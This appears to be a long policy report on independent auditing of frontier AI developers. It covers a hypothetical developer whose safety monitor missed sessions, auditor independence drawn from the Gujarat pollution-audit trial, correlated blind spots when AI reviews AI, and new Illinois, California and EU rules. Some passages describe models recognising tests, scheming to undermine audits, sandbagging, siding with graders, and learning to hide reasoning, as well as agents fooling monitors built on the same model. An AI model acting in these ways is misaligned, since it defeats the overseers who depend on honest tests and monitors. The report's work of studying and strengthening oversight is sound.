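The finding about Norvale's monitor covers January to June. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. In July, Norvale might release a new model, connect its agents to new tools or adjust the monitor's settings. Even an unchanged system can give different answers to the same question, so a single test is weak evidence of how it behaves.

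Most outside assessments of AI currently cover a system at a single point in time, and developers often update their systems without giving evaluators renewed access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that the conclusion lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of them changes. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. A release, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review.

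Software would track whatever changes fastest. At Norvale, a program could continuously check whether the number of sessions staff start matches the number that reach the monitor, and alert the auditor when the two diverge. It could also flag any change to the monitor's settings. It is hard to decide which changes matter, and a trigger that is too sensitive would force auditors to re-examine Norvale every week. Financial auditors have rules of thumb for how large an error must be before it counts, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI.

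### What developers and evaluators want

Developers have a narrower idea of outside review. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practices among the industry group's members, lists three possible roles for outsiders: confirming the developer's own tests, testing the model by different methods, and providing expertise the developer lacks. It explicitly excludes broader auditing.

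Some of this work is valuable because assessors who repeat a developer's tests may find that small changes in wording alter the results, or that the scoring had a hidden bias. The Forum also reasonably argues that few outside organisations are qualified, and that lighter checks may be enough for models far from any dangerous threshold.

The biggest difference is over access. The Frontier Model Forum would give assessors the minimum information necessary and protect training data and model weights, both of which an AAL-3 auditor would see. Its closest equivalent to the Norvale audit is a "holistic review", in which outsiders read a developer's documents and check whether the evidence supports its safety conclusions. The Forum concedes that such documents show how a system is meant to work, not how it actually works. A reviewer limited to Norvale's documents would have missed the research cluster.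 Limiting access to the minimum necessary is reasonable, but the developer shouldn't be the only one who decides what that minimum is.

Evaluators have started to set standards for their own work. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, the research institute RAND and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which has issued a first standard called AEF-1. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose who they are, what they examined, and what limits the developer put on access and publication. Evaluators must be free to choose their own methods and measures of success. They must also disclose conflicts of interest, and their pay cannot depend on the result. These requirements concern how an evaluation is run, so an evaluation can fully meet the standard even if the model is dangerous and fails every test.

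### Keeping secrets on both sides

The most obvious objection to deep access is that auditors might leak what they see, or that spies might steal it from them. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. They propose vetting auditors, having them work on company premises and splitting the most sensitive material among several people.

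Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to answer them, deliberately or by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders cannot fully trust an evaluation unless it protects the privacy of both the evaluator and the developer.

In an August 2026 pilot, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could see neither their questions nor the model's responses. AVERI used unreleased questions from the testing consortium MLCommons, while the Singapore institute wrote its own.

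Both parties put their material into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. They first approved the code that would run there, and the hardware produced a signed record showing that only this code was running. Each side could hide commercially sensitive parts of its code if those parts used only functions from an approved list, none of which could access the network. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the British institute, used only GPT-2 (a small, outdated model) and five rows of sample data.

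The 2026 pilot still required some trust in Google. MINT Research reports that some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, which AVERI accepted, and that Google's own services helped verify the signed record. The model was also small enough to run on a single chip. Encryption added less than 5% in computing overhead, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score.

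The pilot is real progress for testing models. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's account of the pilot, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect it to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies, where the test questions are themselves sensitive. But an enclave would not have helped with Norvale's monitor, because the evidence was in usage records and in what an engineer was willing to say.

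### Weak tests, and models that recognise them

Many tests of frontier models are poor. Models may have seen the questions during training, and the results of attempts to break safeguards depend heavily on the testers' skill. Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks, and sometimes they get only days. Brundage and colleagues also describe developers changing a model partway through a test or substituting a weaker one without notice. Even a good test that finds nothing shows only that the testers failed to produce the dangerous behaviour, and someone more skilled might succeed.

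Shared methods may help in time. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, covers evaluation by third parties. Auditors who state the assurance level also warn readers how little a short test can prove. Much of an audit, such as the comparison of Norvale's logs, does not depend on tests of this kind. The objection is much stronger against a claim such as "this model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon", because records cannot settle it.

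A subtler problem is that models increasingly tell tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues reported. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months away from being capable of very sophisticated scheming to undermine an audit, and that minimum has now passed. They propose that AAL-2 auditors look inside the model for signs of deliberate underperformance. Records of real work should also help, because a model has fewer cues that it is being tested when it is fixing somebody's software.

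In a July 2026 essay summarised by MINT Research, Apollo Research argues that testing the finished model comes too late, because signs of scheming may appear partway through training and no longer be visible in the final version. Apollo wants outsiders to test intermediate versions, read training data and transcripts, and review how the developer responded to warning signs. Reviewing those responses matters because each can look sensible on its own, yet a developer that sees alarming reasoning and repeatedly trains the model on nicer-looking reasoning may teach it to conceal what it is doing.

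Some evidence suggests that models are worth examining partway through training. Apollo tested intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader over the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. This shows that such tendencies can grow during training, but not that a model later hides them. Anthropic already checks its own training environments, but has acknowledged that it missed some faulty ones before training on them.

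Apollo expects these reviews to take up little of developers' time, because they can run alongside training and need not delay a release. But they would expose large amounts of a model's raw reasoning, and a rival might learn from it how the developer trained the model. Apollo therefore proposes that evaluators work on machines the developer controls, with strict limits on how much data can leave.

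### Box-ticking

Companies can learn to satisfy an auditor's checklist without becoming safer. If the checklist asks only whether a monitor was running, Norvale can set its monitor to react to almost nothing and still pass. Standards also take years to revise, while AI systems can change within months.

Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of an audit fixed but let the methods change, with auditors choosing their own tests and using their own judgement. That makes an audit harder to game, but it also gives companies a reason to look for a lenient auditor. To counter this, they propose a body that audits the auditors, partly by having a second team repeat an audit with the same access. They also suggest measuring how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. If two competent teams looked at Norvale's records and disagreed about whether its monitor had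 been running, readers would have little reason to trust either report.

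## What keeps an auditor independent of the company it audits?

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that reports bad news, and competing auditors can win the work by being less strict. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.

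AI developers have leverage over their auditors through access to models as well as money. Brundage and colleagues worry that evaluators will soften their conclusions to keep access to future models.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, many polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and reports to the state regulator. The written rules always included safeguards, some of which people now propose for AI. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

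These safeguards achieved little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit. A random half of the plants got a new system with four changes:

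- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced "back-checks", measuring the same pollutants again in the same places for a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

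Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect them. For particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, auditors reported 7% of plants as above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit, where they would attract least attention, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

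The new system cut that figure by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the change was not just a result of better auditors joining the new system. Some false reporting remained. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, while back-checks found only 14% in that range.

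About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings typically spread). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

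The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, and most of them stayed above the limit. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than 50%. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

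### What the trial does and does not show

The trial is strong evidence that the four changes together made auditors more honest. It can't show how much each one contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. Reported pollution jumped just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise the timing. They doubt that higher fees alone would have helped, since an unsupervised auditor could just keep the extra money. They also doubt that back-checks alone would do much while plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

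The trial also lasted only two years. Given longer, the colleges that made the back-checks might have started to collude with the auditors.

Several features of the Gujarat audits have no equivalent in AI. In Gujarat, a second team could put a probe in the same chimney within a couple of weeks and compare readings. Some claims by AI developers could be checked in a similar way. For example, a second auditor could test Norvale's claim that its monitor covered every internal session by drawing another sample of sessions. But no instrument measures whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Two honest teams could disagree about that, so a bonus for matching the second team might reward agreement more than accuracy.

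Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and more wanted the work than the researchers could use. A random draw among three or four AI evaluators would be much more predictable. The audits in Gujarat were compulsory, so the plants had to let the assigned auditor in. A developer that admits outsiders voluntarily can decline an auditor it dislikes, no matter who pays for the audit.

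The incentive carries over to AI evaluation. Duflo and colleagues believe it exists wherever the audited party hires the auditor, and in 2013 they knew of no audit market that worked any other way. AI evaluators are probably not making up readings, as some auditors in Gujarat did. They are more likely to describe a serious problem too mildly, which would be harder to catch.

### Who pays, and who chooses

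Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund that would both choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its investment in general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels they cite. Even $10 million could probably cover a year of auditing at Brundage and colleagues' highest assurance levels.

The companies would still be the customers, but as a group. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes a report can stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry group, to bring the founding members together and provide the first money. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to address antitrust concerns about competitors pooling resources. A compulsory levy would be more reliable, but it would require a law.

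Insurers could pay auditors instead of the audited companies doing so. Brundage and colleagues see insurers as natural clients for auditors, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. However, an insurer whose policy pays out at most $500 million loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $50 billion, so it has little reason to investigate the risk of the larger one. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to suit the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They did not endorse any payment model but wanted to see progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

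Paying auditors from a neutral fund does little to make them independent if the company still chooses them. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law under which evaluators could have no financial interest in the developer and would be largely free to publish. But the developer would still hire the evaluator, according to *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that quotes the proposal.

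A regulator could assign auditors at its own discretion or at random. If it has discretion, it can send a gentle auditor to a favoured company and a hostile one to a company that has annoyed the government. Random assignment avoids this, but a biosecurity specialist may end up examining a company's computer security. Drawing at random from a shortlist of qualified teams would help, if there are enough of them.

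Frequent reassignment is also expensive, because each new team has to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex clients. Koivula and Tlaie propose requiring assessors to rotate after a set period, as the UK does for auditors of listed companies. Gujarat's three-year limit shows the risk of relying on rotation alone, because an auditor who must leave one plant still needs a reputation that appeals to the next.

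### Shares, jobs and big clients

An auditor may also hope for a job at the company, or own part of it. Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving from an auditor to a company it audits, or the reverse. But AI changes so quickly that someone who sits out for two years may return with outdated knowledge. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a long wait would exclude too many people, recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such ties. Because the lead might then be in charge in name only, they suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings. Research on financial audits has found that this improves results.

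Their similar rule on shares is that lead auditors should hold no direct stake in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose any stake they have. This is a compromise, because an outright ban would remove the conflict of interest but also exclude much of the expertise. Many of the best-qualified people hold shares from an earlier job, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell.

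Financial auditing also has a benchmark for dependence on a single client, typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An audit firm that worked only for frontier developers would need at least ten clients of equal size to meet the 10% benchmark and seven to meet the 15% one, and there are barely that many frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues say that AI may need a higher threshold, or that audit firms could take on other work to reduce their dependence. That work would threaten their independence in another way if it included consulting for the companies they audit, as Arthur Andersen's did.

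### Inspecting the inspectors

Back-checks were the part of the Gujarat package that revealed which auditors were lying. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit AI auditors, which would similarly repeat some of their audits. The proposal is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after Enron's collapse to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The AI body would also set standards, fine auditors and withdraw credentials. It would be a nonprofit so that it could pay more than government salaries, but the government would approve its standards.

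The new body could fall under the influence of the people it supervises, since it would recruit from the same small field. Brundage and colleagues propose giving many of its board seats to people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and letting several governments appoint and remove members. But if companies continued to choose and pay their auditors, as American companies do under the accounting board, auditors would still have an incentive to be lenient, even though inspections could lead to punishment.

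### Private regulators with public goals

A more ambitious proposal would have private bodies do the regulating. Hadfield and Clark set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits. Each AI company must buy the services of one of them. The regulators write the technical rules and compete for customers, and one that fails to achieve the government's outcomes loses its licence. In banking, for example, the government might set a target for consumers' access to credit and let the private regulators work out how to meet it.

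A private regulator could pay for scarce talent and revise a testing method in weeks, while a government agency might need years to change a written rule. But the companies choose their regulator, which gives it the same incentive to please them that corrupted Gujarat's audits. The arrangement therefore depends on the threat that the regulator will lose its licence, and *Regulatory Markets* accepts that the government needs enough expertise of its own to judge outcomes and make that threat credible.

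Outcomes are also easier to judge in banking than in AI safety. A government can count loans every year. If no AI disaster occurs for five years, the private regulators may have been excellent or lucky, and the government would learn which only after a disaster, when revoking a licence would be too late to prevent it. The government could instead set targets for things it can measure, such as how often safeguards fail under attack, but regulators would then have a reason to improve those results even where doing so didn't make AI safer.

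*Both eyes open* (2023) models such a market mathematically and assumes that the government can force companies to work with at least one regulator. It also raises the question of whether start-up regulators would survive or whether AI companies would buy them.

California has passed a much weaker version of this idea. An early version of its Senate Bill 813 let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) says certified developers would receive civil immunity. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects official summaries of the bill's successive versions, describes a weaker protection, under which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Either protection would have made certification valuable to developers and given them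 a reason to prefer lenient certifiers. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the voluntary approach but warned against deciding too early who gets to certify good faith.

Lawmakers later removed the legal protection. A June 2026 version of the bill would have created a commission to set standards for AI auditors and write procedures for suspending those with conflicts of interest, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Two of the commission's seven seats would have gone to businesses that develop or use AI. Fathom, the group behind *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, sponsored that version, and technology trade associations opposed it.

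The final bill dropped the commission as well. It passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and the Senate 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and became law in September 2026. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must act on choosing and regulating "independent verification organizations", bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The official summary of the final law does not mention any requirement for developers to hire one. If there is none, California's licensed verifiers will have no guaranteed customers, and a developer that dislikes their standards can choose not to hire one.

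### Independent tools

Auditors increasingly use AI in their work, so an auditor with no financial ties to a company can still share its blind spots. Suppose Norvale's auditor uses Norvale's own model to search millions of agent transcripts for problems. A trick that fooled the agent may well fool the same model when it reviews the transcript.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on three kinds of independence.

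| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What AI tools the auditor shares with the audited system | Who could falsify the evidence undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, safeguards and hosting | The AI agent itself |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different version of the model, with some shared tools or hosting | The system's operator or the model's provider, but not the agent |
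| 2 | An outside firm that the company hires and pays | At most a cloud service; the model and tools come from another vendor | The provider, but only before an outside witness logs the record |
| 3 | An outsider whom a regulator, insurer or other third party appoints and pays | No AI components | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor gets a 0 if it uses the company's own model to review the agent's account of itself, even if a regulator appointed the auditor.

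The case for different tools rests on a short calculation. Let p₁ be the chance that the company misses a fault, p₂ the chance that the auditor misses it, and ρ the correlation between their misses. A ρ of 0 means the misses are unrelated. If both miss equally often, a ρ of 1 means they always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss a fault is then:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

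The chance that a company and its auditor both miss a fault is the chance that they do so by coincidence, plus an amount for shared blind spots. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, shared blind spots add 0.5 × 0.09, or 4.5 percentage points, for a total of 5.5%. At a correlation of 1, the total is 10%, and the auditor catches nothing the company missed.

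Norvale would miss 100 out of 1,000 faults. An auditor whose errors were independent of Norvale's would miss 10 of those 100, while one whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 with Norvale's would miss 55. Both auditors miss 10% of faults overall, so their track records would look the same. The difference would show up only when comparing which faults Norvale and each auditor missed.

Hiring more auditors with the same blind spots doesn't help much. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat n reviewers whose errors have correlation ρ as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand reviewers are equivalent to just under two. They cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring AI output, so the figure may not apply to auditors, but it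 suggests that using models from different vendors removes only part of the overlap in their errors.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also use their model to compare spending on independent people with spending on independent tools. An outside firm that used the company's AI model family found 8.9% of the faults the company had missed, for the kinds of fault it handled worst. An in-house team with different tools and better-protected records found 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against reading these figures as detection rates for real systems, because they follow from inputs the two chose.

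The model's reporting rates look optimistic after Gujarat. The model assumes that an in-house team reports 60% of the faults it catches and that an outside firm paid by the company reports 90%. Under Gujarat's old system, outside auditors reported only about a third as many violations as the back-checks found, although some of that gap came from auditors who never measured. In the model, the in-house team's advantage from better tools would disappear if it reported only 10% of the faults it caught.

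Using different tools also has drawbacks. The most capable alternative to Norvale's model may belong to its main rival, and Norvale will not want its transcripts passing through that rival's servers. Simple programs that check fixed rules avoid this problem, but they catch only what their programmers thought to check for.

### Too few experts without ties

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed together far more often than chance would predict. Auditors who trained at the companies they now audit might likewise overlook the same things as their former colleagues, even if they have sold all their shares in those companies.

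Few other auditors are available to hire. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, while Apollo Research had perhaps 15 to 20 employees. Every independence rule further reduces the number of eligible auditors. If too few remain, they become hard to replace, and nobody can credibly threaten to withdraw a bad auditor's licence.

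The shortage also makes auditors easier to intimidate. A small nonprofit that publishes a harsh finding could face a lawsuit from a company thousands of times its size, so it may sensibly choose not to audit the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. If that protection is too broad, though, someone harmed by a model might be unable to hold either the developer or a careless auditor liable.

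Universities are the largest untapped source of potential auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose training academic researchers, including graduate students, and certifying them in tiers, so that newcomers could do limited technical work while they learn. Many of those students hope to work for an AI company when they graduate. A long cooling-off period would stop them from taking a job at a company right after auditing it, but it would also discourage many from becoming auditors.

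## What do laws and pledges now require of outside auditors?

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to enact a law requiring frontier developers to hire outside auditors, with annual audits starting in 2028. Six AI companies have since promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026, but nobody can penalise a company for breaking that promise. Under both the law and the pledge, the company picks its own auditor, who mainly checks whether the company follows its own procedures.

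### Which developers Illinois covers

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act's annual audit as a significant step beyond the earlier laws of California and New York.

The audit requirement applies to a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The compute threshold is roughly 170 times the figure that AI21 Labs once published.

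The count of operations includes later rounds of training as well as the first. This partly addresses Brundage and colleagues' complaint about relying on initial training, but the count still leaves out the computation a model uses to produce answers.

The revenue condition seems harder to defend. If Norvale had raised $5 billion from investors but sold only $400 million of services, it would have to publish some basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents to the state, but it would not need an auditor. A company that keeps its best model for internal use earns nothing from selling access to it, so revenue can be low at the companies whose models outsiders can see least.

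The Illinois Act also covers only catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that escapes its developer's or user's control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

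The clause on cyberattacks covers only conduct without human oversight. Oddly, this means an incident could count if one of Norvale's agents wrecked a city's water supply on its own initiative, but apparently not if a criminal gang directed the same model through every step of the attack.

### Compliance is not a safety certificate

From 2028, each large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe how the company handles ten matters, including how it decides that a capability is dangerous, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of internal deployment. The company chooses the content, including the thresholds, which no official has to approve.

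The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with this part of the Act and describes any material deviations. In the report, the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including how much power the senior staff responsible for safety have to do their jobs.

Suppose Norvale promises in its framework to spend three days before each release testing whether the model can attack critical infrastructure. Norvale runs the tests, the testers miss the model's ability to take over water pumps, and the model goes on sale. The auditor can truthfully report that Norvale complied. If Norvale had promised three weeks of tests and stopped after two, the auditor would report a deviation even if the model was harmless.

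This rewards developers for promising little. A framework that commits Norvale to "consider appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to break, while a precise one exposes it to fines. Publication helps a bit, because outsiders can criticise a vague framework, and a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days.

One clause forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, so an auditor checking compliance might also have to judge whether a claim such as "this model poses very little risk" is justified. But the clause exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. METR thought that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and a disagreement of that kind would probably not amount to a violation.

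The required audit does not cover incident reporting, which is in a separate section. Norvale would have 72 hours to tell the state about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injured someone. An auditor would look at how Norvale's framework deals with incidents, but would not have to check that Norvale had reported them all.

### What auditors can see, and who they can be

Under the Illinois Act, the auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes under the Act. In a voluntary review, by contrast, the developer can refuse access. The Act does not specify who decides what is necessary, and it does not mention testing the model or interviewing staff. It also sets no assurance level, so a determined auditor could probably reach something like AAL-2 by sampling logs and computing records,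 while another might only read documents for three weeks.

Developers can require auditors to work on company premises and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. These rules protect secrets, but an auditor who leaves without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes. The Act does not provide for a second team to retrace the auditor's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and the restrictions would make that hard to do.

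The independence rules prohibit the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The report must list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

Otherwise, the developer can choose its auditor fairly freely. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, but no official licenses auditors or vets them beforehand. The Act requires work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", but AI auditors mostly lack the kind of standards that financial auditors have. It doesn't limit how many years an auditor can serve, or expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer consulting services, the business that compromised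 Arthur Andersen as Enron's auditor.

The rules that failed in Gujarat were stricter in some ways than those in Illinois, since auditors there needed a certificate and had to leave a plant after three years. Illinois auditors may still behave better because they will work in public view for a few well-known clients, but they have the same incentive to please those clients.

### Who reads the report

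A developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The Act does not give the auditor a right to comment publicly on the redactions, although METR can do so at Anthropic.

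State officials may not see much more than the public does. The developer sends the redacted report to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. If either asks for access to the auditor's report, the Act again allows redactions. But another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

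This looks like the weakest part of the design. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to withhold a page from the public, but a much weaker one when the reader is the Attorney General. An official who suspects that a company has used a trade-secret claim to hide a bad finding may have to go to court to find out.

A large developer must send the agency, but not the public, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal deployment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The company writes the summary, but the requirement at least covers models that nobody outside the company has used. The federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined had no enforcement before external release.

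### What a violation costs

Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, misleading the public about catastrophic risk and failing to follow one's own framework.

These fines are small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit (AAL-2) costs $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than such an audit would have cost. For a company that barely meets the revenue condition, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The embarrassment of a public lawsuit may matter more to a developer than the fine.

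The audit could lead to enforcement, because a company that breaks the framework violates the law and the published report could give the Attorney General evidence of it. That also makes a lenient auditor more valuable to the company.

The Act gives the state no power to block a model because it is dangerous. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers matters such as names, addresses, major owners and contact details. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

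The audit requirement starts in January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect. That gives the field about a year and a half from the bill's passage to build auditing expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Auditors may need all of that time because so few specialists work outside the companies. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first published report might not appear until 2029.

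### Disclosure without an audit

Illinois's frontier AI safety law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. The RAISE Act, short for Responsible AI Safety and Education, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

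Neither state's law requires a developer to hire an auditor. MultiState reports that advocates in both states pushed for audit requirements, but lawmakers left them out of the final laws. SB 53 does require a large developer to disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from disclosure to verification. If Norvale published the false claim that its monitor had covered all internal use, a disclosure law could punish the falsehood, but only after somebody discovered it, most likely an employee willing to report the company. An auditor with access to the logs would have a decent chance of finding the missing sessions without a whistleblower.

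California's other law, SB 813, will regulate verifiers but apparently won't require developers to hire them. Illinois will require developers to hire auditors, who don't need approval from a state agency. A developer could satisfy the Illinois law by hiring a California-approved verifier that also met the Illinois rules. That would be better than either law on its own, but neither state requires it.

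### The European exemptions

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) provides for outside tests of a model, not an audit of the company. Developers can sign the Code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code concerns models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model has this potential if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

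Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test such a model, with two exemptions. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one whose risks it has already found acceptable. The second exemption applies if the developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, but failed to appoint any. In that case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

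Both exemptions have a sensible purpose, since repeating every test on a slightly altered model would waste scarce experts' time, and a developer can't hire evaluators who don't exist. But the developer makes the initial judgement that the new model is as safe as the old one, and an outsider ought to check that. A developer searching for evaluators could also offer so little time or access that no serious evaluator would accept.

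The EU's penalties are much larger. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to comply with the AI Act, but can try to show that it does in another way.

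### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Amazon and Microsoft, which also train large models, did not sign.

The Accord has four layers of control, which The Beijing News' *加强对前沿人工智能模型的安全管控 美国多家科技企业签署协议* (2026) sets out:

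- The company builds internal controls and monitoring to stop its models from breaking into or accessing computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and fixes problems.
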